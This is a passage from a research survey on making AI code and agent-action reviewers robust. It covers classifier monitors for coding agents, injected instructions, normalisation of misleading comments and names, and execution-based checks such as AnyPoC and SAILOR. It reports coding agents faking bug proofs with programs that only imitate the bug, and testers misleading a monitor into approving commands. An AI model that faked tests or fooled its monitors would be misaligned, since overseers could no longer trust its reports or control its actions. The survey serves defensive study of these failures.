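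A fast first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, compared with 8.5% for the first check alone. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

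People may do worse than a classifier at reviewing the same kind of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

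According to OpenAI, the equivalent reviewer in its coding agent, Codex, normally also reads the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it approved 99.1% of the real requests in their usability test and correctly denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. They also found that testers could sometimes mislead it into approving commands.

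An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned compared the two products on attacks that planted instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with Anthropic's classifier, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. The underlying models differed too much for this to show that removing text makes a better classifier. With these protections off, the success rate was only 0.09% for the Claude models, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

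False alarms also occur with actions. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan (2026) reports that a faulty update in July made Codex treat ordinary uploads to private repositories as data theft. These false alarms came from an error in the reviewer's instructions rather than from alarming words in the code.

None of these figures comes from a test that changed only the comments or names inside a command. Anthropic's classifier reads scripts that the agent writes in its commands, and the company does not describe removing comments from them.

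## Changing what the model reads

Anthropic keeps an agent's explanations away from the classifier that approves its actions. A scanner can do something similar with source code through normalisation, which deletes or standardises inert text before the model reads it. Normalisation can guarantee that some edits don't affect the model's verdict, which instructions to the model can't do.

### Normalising the four versions of `find`

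A normaliser is an ordinary program with fixed rules, not a language model. For `find`, it could work in five steps:

1. Parse the file into a syntax tree. The comment in version B disappears here, because the lexical analyser drops it.
2. Delete docstrings, which the parser keeps. `find` has none.
3. Delete branches that provably never run, such as the `if False` block in version D.
4. Rename local variables in order of appearance. `part` and `escaped_symbol` both become `v0`, and `sql` and `safe_query` both become `v1`.
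5. Write the tree out as text in a standard layout.

All four versions produce the same result.

```python
def find(cur, symbol):
    v0 = "'" + symbol + "'"
    v1 = "SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = " + v0
    cur.execute(v1)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Deleting dead code has to come before renaming, because otherwise a variable inside the dead branch would use up a number and shift the numbers of all the later variables.

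Deleting dead code also needs care. Python treats any function that contains the keyword `yield` as a generator, even if the `yield` can never run. A generator hands back its results one at a time, so deleting a dead branch that contains the only `yield` would change what the function returns.

### What the guarantee covers

Let N(P) be the normalised text of program P, and let g be any classifier that reads only that text. The combined system is f(P) = g(N(P)). If N(P) = N(Q), then g receives the same input for both programs, so

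p(verdict | q, N(P)) = p(verdict | q, N(Q)).

This holds for every model, however easily misled, and needs no testing. Two runs can still differ because of the model's randomness, but the inert text can't be the cause. The verdict may also be wrong, and a model that misses the flaw in the normalised text will miss it in all four versions.

The guarantee covers only the differences that the normaliser erases. In `find`, it keeps the function's name and the parameter `symbol`, because other files may rely on them. It also keeps library names and the contents of strings. Building the query in one line instead of two changes the normalised text but not the function's behaviour. A branch under the condition `n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1` stays unless the normaliser can prove that n is always a whole number.

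No normaliser can close all of these gaps. If one gave two programs the same text exactly when they were equivalent, comparing the texts would decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do.

### Normalisers in practice

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) built a normaliser much like this one to find out how language models recognise code they wrote themselves. It deletes comments, docstrings and type annotations, and renames local variables, parameters and nested functions. The normalised programs passed their tests as often as the originals.

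Before normalisation, most of the models picked the longer and better documented of two solutions as their own. Afterwards, 10 of 12 retested results were no better than chance, and the other two reflected a difference in length that the normaliser had left. The normaliser had removed the clues that the language models were using but left others in the code, since a simple classifier trained on short sequences of characters could still tell most pairs of authors apart.

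It also took three attempts to get right. The first version left some names unchanged, and the second broke import statements inside functions. Each time, Barkhordar and Thapa had to repeat the judgments on the affected code.

Detecting malware requires more drastic changes, because malware often hides its behaviour in encoded text or among large amounts of harmless code. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for JavaScript packages, developed partly at Socket, which sells a scanner. The tool decodes hidden code, separates out bundled libraries, keeps the statements that may affect sensitive operations, and shortens long names and values.

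Tests of the tool used 512 large files, two scanners and three models. The scanners could analyse between 69.1% and 85.7% of the files without the tool and at least 98.8% with it, and the share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. Much of that gain may come from reading files that were previously too long, rather than from removing misleading text. The tool also doesn't guarantee that the code it keeps is strictly equivalent to the original, because it only estimates which statements matter and could discard one that does.

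Normalisation can also hurt a model trained on code that wasn't normalised the same way. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that PDBERT, a small detector trained on code with line breaks, did about 6.9% worse when the researchers removed them. Code for a specialised detector should therefore be normalised the same way in training and in use.

### Thornton's trial of remedies

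After finding that deceptive comments had little average effect, Thornton tried four remedies on four of the commercial models:

- **Stripping** removed all comments.
- **Two passes** had the model judge the code with and without comments, and counted a flaw as detected if either pass caught it.
- **Static-analysis hints** put the findings of rule-based tools in the prompt for the model to verify.
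- **Anomaly warnings** told the model about suspicious comments, which about 30 rules had picked out.

The table shows the detection rates. The last column shows how many of 57 earlier misses each remedy recovered.

| Remedy | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deceptive comments) | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | n/a |
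| Stripping | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 17 |
| Two passes | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 20 |
| Static-analysis hints | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 27 |
| Anomaly warnings | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 0 |

Thornton concludes that stripping comments hurts weaker models by removing helpful context, and advises against it. The main evidence is that DeepSeek's score fell from 93% to 89% when comments were stripped. But DeepSeek got the same two scores in the main experiment, 93% on code with deceptive comments and 89% on code without comments, and Thornton treats that difference as non-significant (p = 0.22). Stripping turns the first kind of code into the second, so Thornton needs further evidence to conclude that the same difference shows harm.

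Two of the other three models improved by 3 and 4 points after stripping. The comments were also misleading, so it isn't clear what helpful context they contained. This trial didn't include the three open models, which were by far the weakest in the main experiment.

The rows are not fully comparable, because the remedies seem to have been tested on an easier set of cases. Every rate for a remedy matches a whole number of detections out of 290, while the rates without a remedy come from at most 100 programs per model. That total would fit two commented versions of all 100 programs plus the three elaborate versions of the 30 easier ones. At the commercial models' detection rates for bare code, this mix alone would raise the average by about 1.6 points.

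If so, stripping did about a point worse than no remedy on average, a difference too small to mean much, and static-analysis hints did 2 to 3 points better. An easier mix would also explain how anomaly warnings could recover none of the earlier misses and still have a higher average rate than no remedy.

Static-analysis hints had an advantage in the trial because static analysis could detect every flaw in Thornton's programs, so the hints could point to the right answer each time. Repeating the tools' findings might have been enough to score 100%. In real projects, these tools miss flaws and raise false alarms, and the trial doesn't show how a model responds when a hint is wrong or missing. A clean scan might even make a model more likely to call code safe, as a firm assertion that a flaw was absent did with GPT-4o-mini in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

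Two passes give the model two chances to catch each flaw, so detection could rise even if the model reads the same text both times. A fair control would give the model the unchanged code twice. Similarly, a rerun with no changes would probably recover some of the 57 misses. Like the main experiment, the trial couldn't measure false alarms, which a second pass is likely to increase.

The simplest remedy was to tell the models to treat comments as untrusted. With that instruction, the five commercial models lost 4 detections instead of 14. They lost 10 when they had to list the program's inputs and sensitive operations and trace the data between them. Thornton suggests that this fixed procedure made unexpected flaws harder to spot. These counts leave out any detections the models gained, so they may partly reflect how consistent the verdicts were.

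### What honest text is worth

Contrary to Thornton's advice, Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis, which it calls "trivial but highly effective", and replacing variable names with neutral ones. It reports no test of either measure, but its experiment indicates the effect of removing comments, because the models also judged every script without comments.

Averaged over the seven models, the detection rate was 68.0% without comments, 67.4% with 20 reassuring comments and 74.6% with 1,000. So stripping 20 comments would have made almost no difference on average, although it would have restored the detection rate of the one model that fell from 90% to 67%. Stripping 1,000 would have lowered the average, because most of the models treated so many safety claims as suspicious. A scanner could keep that evidence by counting such comments before deleting them.

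The case for neutral names depends on how many programs have false ones. In Shen and colleagues' description task, GPT-4o-mini scored 88.3% with the original names, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with false names. If a share w of programs has false names, leaving names alone gives an average accuracy of

88.3(1 − w) + 67.9w.

This falls below 79.7 when w exceeds about 42%. The break-even point is 27% for Llama 3 70B and 30% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. A company that reviews its own code is unlikely to have that many false names, so neutral names would make its reviews less accurate. A malware scanner might receive code with that many, especially once attackers learn that names affect its verdicts. These figures come from older models and a task in which names are unusually helpful. They also count all errors equally, although a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm.

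Shen and colleagues themselves say that their results don't establish neutral names as a universal safeguard.

### Comparing verdicts with and without the text

A scanner can run the model on both the original code and the normalised version and compare the verdicts. If the model classifies version B of `find` as safe but flags the normalised function, the comment is a likely reason, and a reviewer knows which claim to check. If the model flags only the original, the text may contain an accurate warning or just an alarming word.

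Cloudflare also recommends checking safety claims in the text against what the program does. Comparing verdicts would show where this check is most needed.

The scanner can also flag a program if the model judges either the original or the normalised code unsafe. Text that the normaliser removes can then add a warning, but it can't cancel one the model gives on the normalised code. Honest comments can still help the model find a flaw, but they can no longer clear a program that looks suspicious without them.

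Using two passes raises more false alarms. If each pass wrongly flags 10% of safe programs, and the errors are independent, at least one pass will flag 19% of them. Some disagreements between the passes will also be noise. If verdicts changed as often as in the plain rerun in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a scanner that checked 10,000 files would find about 550 disagreements even if the text had no effect. The scanner should therefore rerun both versions before attributing a disagreement to the text.

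Thornton's two-pass remedy used this either-or rule, but nobody in the studies covered here has tested whether the disagreements themselves reveal misleading text.

### Giving the model a slice of the program

Normalisation keeps all the code that runs, most of which may have nothing to do with a flaw. A program slice keeps only the statements that can affect a chosen point. For the call `cur.execute(sql)` in version A of `find`, the slice would include the two lines that build the query but not the line that returns the rows.

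*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) uses slices to look for memory errors in C and C++ programs. The analysis tool Joern first turns the program into a code property graph, which combines its syntax tree with the order in which statements can run and how they depend on each other. One language model reads the code and writes a query that searches the graph for a dangerous path. Joern then collects all the code that influences the path, and a second language model judges whether the resulting slice is vulnerable. The slices were 68% to 91% smaller than the original code.

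Accuracy was higher with slices than with full code on all three datasets where the researchers compared them. On PrimeVul, a carefully checked collection of real functions, it was 72.5% with slices and 48.8% with full code. But the second model was trained on slices rather than full code, so the comparison favors slices.

They then edited the slices without changing what the code does. The table shows the results on SVEN, a set of real security fixes that the models had not trained on.

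| Edit to the slices | Vulnerable functions flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Parameters renamed | 70% | 56% |
| Dead code inserted | 63% | 62% |
| Body moved into a new function | 87% | 62% |

Lekssays and colleagues describe the system as robust, and on computer-generated programs its detection rate did stay at about 80% throughout. On SVEN, however, the model's answers changed much more than its accuracy shows. The reported precision implies that it flagged roughly three quarters of the safe functions before the edits and little more than a third after dead code was added. It also made many fewer correct detections, so the dead code mainly made it more likely to answer "safe".

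Removing comments had no effect, because the slices contain none. But the model that writes the query still reads the original code with its comments, and a misleading comment might lead it to search for the wrong flaw. Because the edits were made to the slices rather than the original programs, the experiment did not test this possibility, and the slicer could not discard the dead code before the second model read it.

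### Teaching a model to distrust names

Another option is to leave the code unchanged and change how the model treats it. Shen and colleagues first tried prompts. In one, they gave the model examples of renamed code with correct answers. In another, they warned it that names might have been altered and told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering.

Both kinds of prompt recovered some of the accuracy lost to false names, with little effect on ordinary code. But for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, even the best result stayed below the score for code that actually had placeholder names. A normaliser would have reached that score because it would have given the model exactly that code. Asking a model to ignore names is therefore less effective than removing them.

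They also retrained three small models to summarise code, using code with ordinary names, placeholders or an equal mixture of the two. The table gives CodeT5's scores, which measure overlap with human-written summaries.

| Names in training | Tested on original names | Tested on placeholders | Tested on false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
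| Mixture | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

Training on placeholders helped most against false names but lowered the score on ordinary code. Training on the mixture avoided that drop and worked just as well on placeholders, but it barely helped with false names. A model that has learned to classify code without names may therefore still rely on them when they are present. The other two models showed much the same pattern.

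### Building invariance into the model

Training makes a model less likely to respond to an edit, but a suitable design can make a response impossible. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, did this for changes in the order of statements. For example, `x=2; y=4` does the same as `y=4; x=2`. If G is the set of allowed reorderings, the model f must satisfy

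f(g(c)) = f(c) for every code block c and every g in G.

The model, SymC, is a variant of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers compute how much each part of the input influences every other part. Without information about position, these layers treat the input as an unordered collection. SymC adds information about which statements depend on which others. A permitted reordering moves statements without changing those dependencies, so each statement keeps the same internal representation. Averaging the representations then gives the same result for any permitted order, whatever the model has learned.

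In function name prediction, reordering statements changed 43% of GPT-4's answers, 18% of CodeLlama's and none of SymC's. GPT-4's overall score barely moved, from 30.3 to 30.7, so the score alone would have hidden these changes. Some of them may have been due to ordinary randomness. In defect detection, the same kind of edit changed 13.5% of GPT-4's verdicts and 1.3% to 6.8% of verdicts from the other models that lack SymC's guarantee against such changes.

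The guarantee doesn't extend to dead code. It requires every edit in G to have an inverse, but a deleted dead block can't be recovered from the remaining program. Pei and colleagues suggest that a different theory, without inverses, could cover such edits. Deleting comments raises the same problem. Normalisation avoids it because it only has to convert every version to the same text, not recover the original.

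Consistent renaming has an inverse, and the researchers say their framework could include it, but SymC's guarantee covers only reordering. Code Llama did better overall than SymC on kinds of edit it had not trained on. The researchers attribute this to Code Llama's greater knowledge of natural language.

### Training on equivalent programs

Later work has mostly returned to training, which can cover more kinds of edit but comes with no guarantees. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) notes the common finding that training on one kind of edit helps a model handle that kind, and examines whether the benefit carries over to others.

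He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, trained small models that turn a program into a list of numbers, which other software can use to compare or sort programs. They made equivalent versions of each function by renaming variables, converting loops, rewriting increments and reversing conditions. Training then pulled equivalent versions together and pushed other programs away. For a program i and an equivalent version p, the relevant loss is

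−log( exp(s(i, p)) / Σ exp(s(i, j)) ),

where s measures the similarity of two lists and the sum runs over every other program j in the batch, including p. The loss is small when i is much closer to p than to the rest.

This improved performance on edited code in every comparison. The median gain was 8.1 percentage points for finding equivalent programs and 3.6 for sorting programs by the problem they solve. These gains recovered only part of the performance lost to the edits, and He and colleagues claim invariance only to the family of edits used in training. One of those edits, changing `x += e` to `x = x + e`, doesn't always preserve behaviour in Python. If `x` is a list that another variable also refers to, only `x += e` changes the other variable's list, so training on such a pair teaches the model to ignore a real difference in behaviour.

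Large generative models can instead learn by writing equivalent programs. *SemRep* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model when its rewritten program compiled and gave the same test results as the original, then trained it to edit code. The model was 6.7% more robust to behaviour-preserving changes than one trained only on editing with the same training budget. Tests can miss differences in behaviour, so a rewritten program could earn the full reward without being equivalent to the original. Neither Li and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested their models on security verdicts.

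## Basing a verdict on execution

Normalisation and training change how a model reads a program. A scanner can instead check the model's findings, accepting each one only if a run of the program, or an argument about all its possible runs, supports it. The false comment in version B of `find` may still affect which code the model flags, but it can't affect which rows the database returns when the query runs.

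### What such a verdict needs

The first requirement is a property, a precise statement of what the program must never do. For example, `find` must never return a row whose symbol differs from the text the user typed, whereas "`find` is safe" is too vague to test.

The program also needs an environment to run in. `find` does nothing without a database, so the tester builds a small one with two shares, ABC and XYZ. If the table were empty, the harmful input would return no rows and the test would not reveal the flaw.

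The next step is to decide which inputs the verdict should cover. If users can type anything, it should cover every possible string. If every caller picks a ticker from a fixed list, it only needs to cover that list, and `find` may well satisfy the property.

The tester then needs a record of the program's effects, here the returned rows, and a rule for turning that record into a verdict. The code below combines the five parts.

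```python
import sqlite3

cur = sqlite3.connect(":memory:").cursor()
cur.execute("CREATE TABLE stocks (symbol TEXT, price REAL)")
cur.execute("INSERT INTO stocks VALUES ('ABC', 10), ('XYZ', 20)")

def judge(symbol):
    rows = find(cur, symbol)
    if any(row[0] != symbol for row in rows):
        return "vulnerable"
    return "unknown"
```

The verdict is "unknown" for the input `ABC` and "vulnerable" for the harmful input traced earlier. All four versions of `find` get the same verdicts, because comments, variable names and dead code don't affect `rows`. Rewritings that a normaliser would miss, such as building the query in one line, also get the same verdicts.

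An ordinary name such as `O'Brien` produces a malformed query, and the database raises an error. The error doesn't violate the property, since no wrong row comes back, but it would violate one that also ruled out crashes.

People can agree on what a program did when it ran and still disagree about whether it has the property being judged. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests bug reports by running code. Developers classed two of the bugs it found as intended behaviour and revised their documentation instead of the program.

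### One witness against many clean runs

Let X be the set of inputs, and let bad(x) mean that the program violates the property on input x. The two possible verdicts are

vulnerable: bad(x) for at least one x in X,

safe: not bad(x) for every x in X.

One input that causes a violation proves that the code is flawed. Runs without a violation can't prove that it is free of flaws unless they cover every input in X. A tester could run `find` on all 12,356,630 tickers of one to five capital letters without seeing a violation, because none of them contains the quotation mark that triggers the flaw.

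Showing that code is safe requires an argument that covers every input. For example, the query in the dead branch of version D uses a placeholder, so the database only compares the user's text with each symbol. It returns a row only if the two are equal, so no string can make it return the wrong row.

Even this argument depends on the environment. If someone has set the column to ignore case, typing `abc` returns the row for ABC, and `judge` reports a harmless match as a flaw.

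The asymmetry also makes wrong dismissals the mistake to worry about when scanning code for bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies warnings from tools that check code without running it. One run that triggers the error is enough to confirm a warning, whereas dismissing it means claiming that no run can trigger the error. A model can write a plausible explanation for either decision, but a wrong dismissal hides a real bug.

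### Methods for gathering evidence

The simplest method is isolated execution, which runs the program in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't do lasting harm. `judge` works this way, but someone has to supply the harmful input.

Fuzzing generates inputs automatically, but it also needs an automatic way to detect errors. For C and C++ programs, this is usually a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. A memory checker would not detect the flaw in `find`, which returns too many rows without misusing memory. Fuzzers also can't test code that their setup doesn't run. For example, the standard fuzzing setup for Binutils, a collection of tools for compiled programs, leaves out the linker, which joins compiled files together.

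Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, found a flaw in that linker using symbolic execution. This method treats an input as an unknown and collects the conditions it must meet for the program to follow a given path. A solver then looks for a value that meets them all. The linker copies `size` bytes into a block of memory after checking that the block exists, but not that the data fits. In the researchers' test, the block held 16 bytes and the source 512, so an overflow required

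16 < `size` ≤ 512.

The solver returned 17, which is a witness. The difficulty is that the number of paths can double with every condition in the program. Someone also has to write a harness, a small program that sets up the data the tested function expects. (This is not the kind of harness that gives an agent its tools.)

A sound static analyser tracks every value a variable could have without running the code, and adds extra values when it can't be exact. If it finds no error, the program as modelled has none, but an error it does report may come from a value that could never occur.

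An Android audio driver shows the benefit. The driver checks that a value is no greater than 16 before using it to fill an array of 16 elements. The value is a signed 64-bit number, so a negative one passes the check, and the driver then keeps only its lowest 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) becomes 17, and the loop writes one place past the end of the array. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model both overlooked this bug. A sound analyser that starts from the full range of 64-bit numbers would not rule it out.

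Machine-checked proof gives the strongest result. A person or a model writes an argument that the program always satisfies the property, and a small trusted program checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of C matched a formal specification. This took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Language models may have reduced that effort, since they can now write equivalence proofs for small programs.

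| Method | What it establishes | What it misses | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | What happened on one input | All other inputs and environments | $2.61 to $5.02 per bug report, in Zhao and colleagues' tests |
| Fuzzing with memory checks | A crash, with the input that causes it | Flaws that don't misuse memory, and code it can't reach | 48 hours to check that edits preserved behaviour, in Zhu and colleagues' study |
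| Symbolic execution | An input that reaches the error in the harness | Paths it has no time to explore, and states the harness leaves out | 2.7 minutes per suspected flaw, in Shafiuzzaman and colleagues' study |
| Sound static analysis | That no input causes the error in the model of the program | Nothing within the model, but it raises false alarms | About 10 minutes and $0.50 per warning, in Li and colleagues' study |
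| Machine-checked proof | That the stated property holds for all inputs | Errors in the specification and in assumptions about the environment | About 20 person-years for seL4 |

### Rice's theorem and Cohen's virus

None of these methods can give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can do so for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

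The proof turns any such checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose that a checker always finishes and always correctly decides whether a function can return the wrong rows. Take any program A and any input a, and write this function:

```python
def find_after(cur, symbol):
    run(A, a)
    return find(cur, symbol)
```

Here `run` executes A on a without access to the database and discards the result. If A finishes, `find_after` then behaves like `find`, so it can return the wrong rows. If A never finishes, `find_after` never sends a query, so it can't return the wrong rows. The checker's verdict on `find_after` would therefore reveal whether A finishes on a. No algorithm can determine that for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

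The same argument works for any other property if `find` is replaced with a program that has it. This assumes that a program that loops forever lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the replacement for `find` must be a program that lacks it.

Fred Cohen reached a similar result for malicious code in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector D always correctly decides whether a program is a virus. Cohen imagined a program that runs D on itself and spreads only if D answers "not a virus". D is wrong if it answers "virus", because the program then never spreads, and wrong if it answers "not a virus", because the program then spreads.

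Both results concern tools that must answer yes or no for every program. A tool that may also answer "unknown" avoids the contradiction because it can give that answer for Cohen's program. A tool that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, but it would be useless. A tool's usefulness therefore depends on how often it can give a definite answer on the code people actually write, and neither theorem sets a limit on that.

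Narrower questions can also be decidable. For example, a tester can run a program for ten seconds to find out whether it breaks a rule in that time on a particular input and machine.

### Earlier detectors that looked at meaning

Researchers tried to base malware detection on behaviour long before language models. Antivirus programs in the early 2000s mostly searched for known sequences of bytes, so malware authors could evade them by changing the code without changing its behaviour.

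In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2005) replaced the byte sequences with templates that describe behaviour. A template might describe a loop that reads data from one area of memory, decodes it, writes it to another area and runs the result. The template uses placeholders instead of particular registers (the processor's storage slots). To match it, the detector has to find instructions that have the same effect and show that any instructions between them don't change the relevant values. Renamed registers, reordered code and inserted junk therefore made little difference, and one template could catch several variants of a worm.

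The detector still depended partly on how the code was written. It could treat doubling a number and shifting its binary digits one place to the left as different operations, although both give the same result. An expert also had to write a template for each behaviour. The detector had to recover the program's structure from machine code, and this fails if the malicious part is still encrypted.

Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2007), in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, worked out what such a detector can guarantee. They represented a program P by S(P), the set of its possible execution traces, and used a function α to discard irrelevant details from a trace. In simplified form, P contains the malware M if

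α(S(M)) ⊆ α(S(P′)),

where P′ is some part of P. They called a detector complete for a set of disguises if it catches every version of the malware that uses them, and sound if it never flags a clean program. They proved that the 2005 detector was complete for several common disguises.

The guarantee covers only the listed disguises, as a normaliser's does, and it assumes that earlier stages of the analysis recover the program correctly. The same year, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda showed in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* that they could evade detectors of this type by hiding simple constants behind computations that are provably hard to analyse. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough.

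### Findings that count only after a run

Recent systems use a language model to search for flaws and leave the final check to another component. If that component is a second model, it may accept whatever the first one wrote. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) raises this problem, and its system instead runs a test in a sandbox and records whether the test reaches the suspect code. If the test can't run, the report lists the unresolved conditions.

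A model can also fake a test. Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents, when asked to prove a bug report, often wrote a separate program that only imitated the bug, or relied on an unrealistic setup. AnyPoC therefore divides the work between agents. One checks the report against the code, and another writes and runs a test. A third, which can't see the second's reasoning, reruns the test in a fresh workspace and has instructions to trust only its own results.

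The researchers tried AnyPoC on 96 real bugs and 96 false reports from seven large projects, and checked every submitted proof by hand.

| System | False reports rejected, of 96 | Proofs submitted | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 4 | 186 | 43 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 82 | 82 | 62 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 14 | 169 | 47 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 92 | 67 | 61 |

About three quarters of the plain agents' proofs were invalid, compared with 24% and 9% for the two versions of AnyPoC. Half of the false reports came from a set that AnyPoC had already rejected, so the comparison favours it. But of the 48 false reports that people had filed, it rejected 40 with Claude Code and 47 with Codex. AnyPoC helped less with proving real bugs. Of the 48 that people had reported, Codex alone proved 24 and AnyPoC with Codex proved 26.

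Even a low error rate can leave many false alarms when most reports are wrong. In the researchers' own search for new bugs, about 2,700 reports contained 121 genuine new bugs. If 50 of every 1,000 reports were true and AnyPoC with Codex performed as it did in the test, it would submit valid proofs for about 32 of the true reports and invalid proofs for about 40 of the false ones. A person would still have to check these 70 or so proofs, but that is far less work than checking 1,000 reports.

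Of the false reports that AnyPoC rejected, it rejected an average of 72% at the first stage, where an agent only reads the code. If a misleading comment persuades that agent that a true report is false, AnyPoC never tests the bug. Checking by execution stops misleading text from creating a confirmed finding, but the text can still cause a real bug to be missed.

### From a crash to an attack

SAILOR, a system by Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, requires both a solver check and a run. A static analyser flags suspicious places in the code, a language model writes a harness for each, and symbolic execution looks for an input that triggers the suspected error. SAILOR then replays that input against the project's unmodified code with a memory checker on.

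In ten C and C++ projects, the static analyser produced 87,385 suspected flaws. Symbolic execution triggered 1,345 of them, and 421 of those crashed the real code. More than two thirds of the solver's witnesses failed on replay, so the harness step clearly needs a check. Reports from models alone did much worse. Only 5 of 1,781 findings from GPT-5 led to a confirmed crash, as did 12 of 430 from an agent using Claude Opus 4.6.

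A finding can be true even if its replay fails. All 12 of the solver's findings for the database program SQLite failed replay because the functions need a valid open database, which the replay couldn't reconstruct. None of the harnesses for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, compiled.

SAILOR often calls a function deep inside a project and fills in its data directly. When a replay succeeds, the crash proves that the function fails in that state, but an attacker may have no way to get the whole program into that state.

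*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating two kinds of proof. A proof of vulnerability makes an instrumented copy of the program violate a security property. A proof of exploitability must give an attacker a new ability, such as reading a private file, against a realistic installation.

The test for reading files is a good example of the five requirements:

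- The property is that an outsider can't read private files.
- The environment is a working installation of the program, with a random secret in a private file.
- The inputs are whatever a language model, in the role of attacker, can send over the network.
- The record is the text that the model's attack returns.
- The rule accepts the attack only if that text contains the secret.

The model can't guess the secret or learn it from comments in the source code. People only need to review the environment and the rule, and the system can then reuse both for many suspected flaws.

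In a scan of 50 widely used projects, Antiproof started with 17,574 suspected flaws and produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 of exploitability. The gap between the two counts varied greatly by project. The FreeBSD operating system had 180 proofs of vulnerability but only three of exploitability, while the AI software vLLM had 56 and 49. The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 per proof of exploitability.

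These counts don't give a false-alarm rate. The researchers chose 100 findings to review by hand and report to developers, and have so far received 12 CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws. They also point out that a failed attack doesn't show that a program is safe, since another attack might succeed.

### Company scanners

Companies have adopted similar checks but publish less about the checks' errors. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a scanner that tests suspected flaws in a sandbox "where possible". OpenAI reports that the scanner's false-positive rate fell by more than 50% during the trial but doesn't give the rate before or after. The *Codex Security* documentation says the sandbox test covers "high-signal issues", so some findings may reach users without it.

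Anthropic pays outside security firms to check its models' findings. By May 2026, the company and six firms had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that its Mythos model had rated serious, and judged more than 90% of those assessed to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. That implies a false-alarm rate below 10%, though the assessed findings may not be typical of the full set.

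Human checking is slow. Anthropic says that while its researchers were reproducing and reporting the first bug Claude had found in the Firefox browser, Claude found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. In a critical review, *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts*, the security company VulnCheck calculates that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers five months into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for flaws with Mythos. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629.

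### Letting an analyser dismiss warnings

The systems above confirm flaws. Li and colleagues built EVIDENT for the harder job of dismissing false warnings, which requires an argument that covers every possible run. A language model writes a harness around the suspect code, and the sound static analyser Frama-C/Eva examines the result. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the analyser rules out the error.

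This arrangement can miss bugs because the analyser examines the harness rather than the original program. For the audio driver, a model might write a harness that limits the value to a plausible range, between 0 and 16. The analyser would then correctly prove the harness safe, even though the driver still had its bug. A misleading comment about the expected range could make this mistake more likely.

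EVIDENT therefore makes the model let every relevant number take any value its type allows. It also checks that the harness doesn't restrict those values later, and that the analysis reaches the suspect line without skipping earlier steps. If a harness keeps failing these checks, EVIDENT marks the result "unresolved" and keeps the warning.

The test used 200 warnings about Android drivers, 160 of them false alarms and 40 real bugs. The table compares EVIDENT with two of its variants and with systems in which a model decides, all using GPT-5.5.

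| System | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT, but the model chooses input ranges and nothing checks the harness | 116 | 9 |
| BugLens, an earlier filter based on a model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
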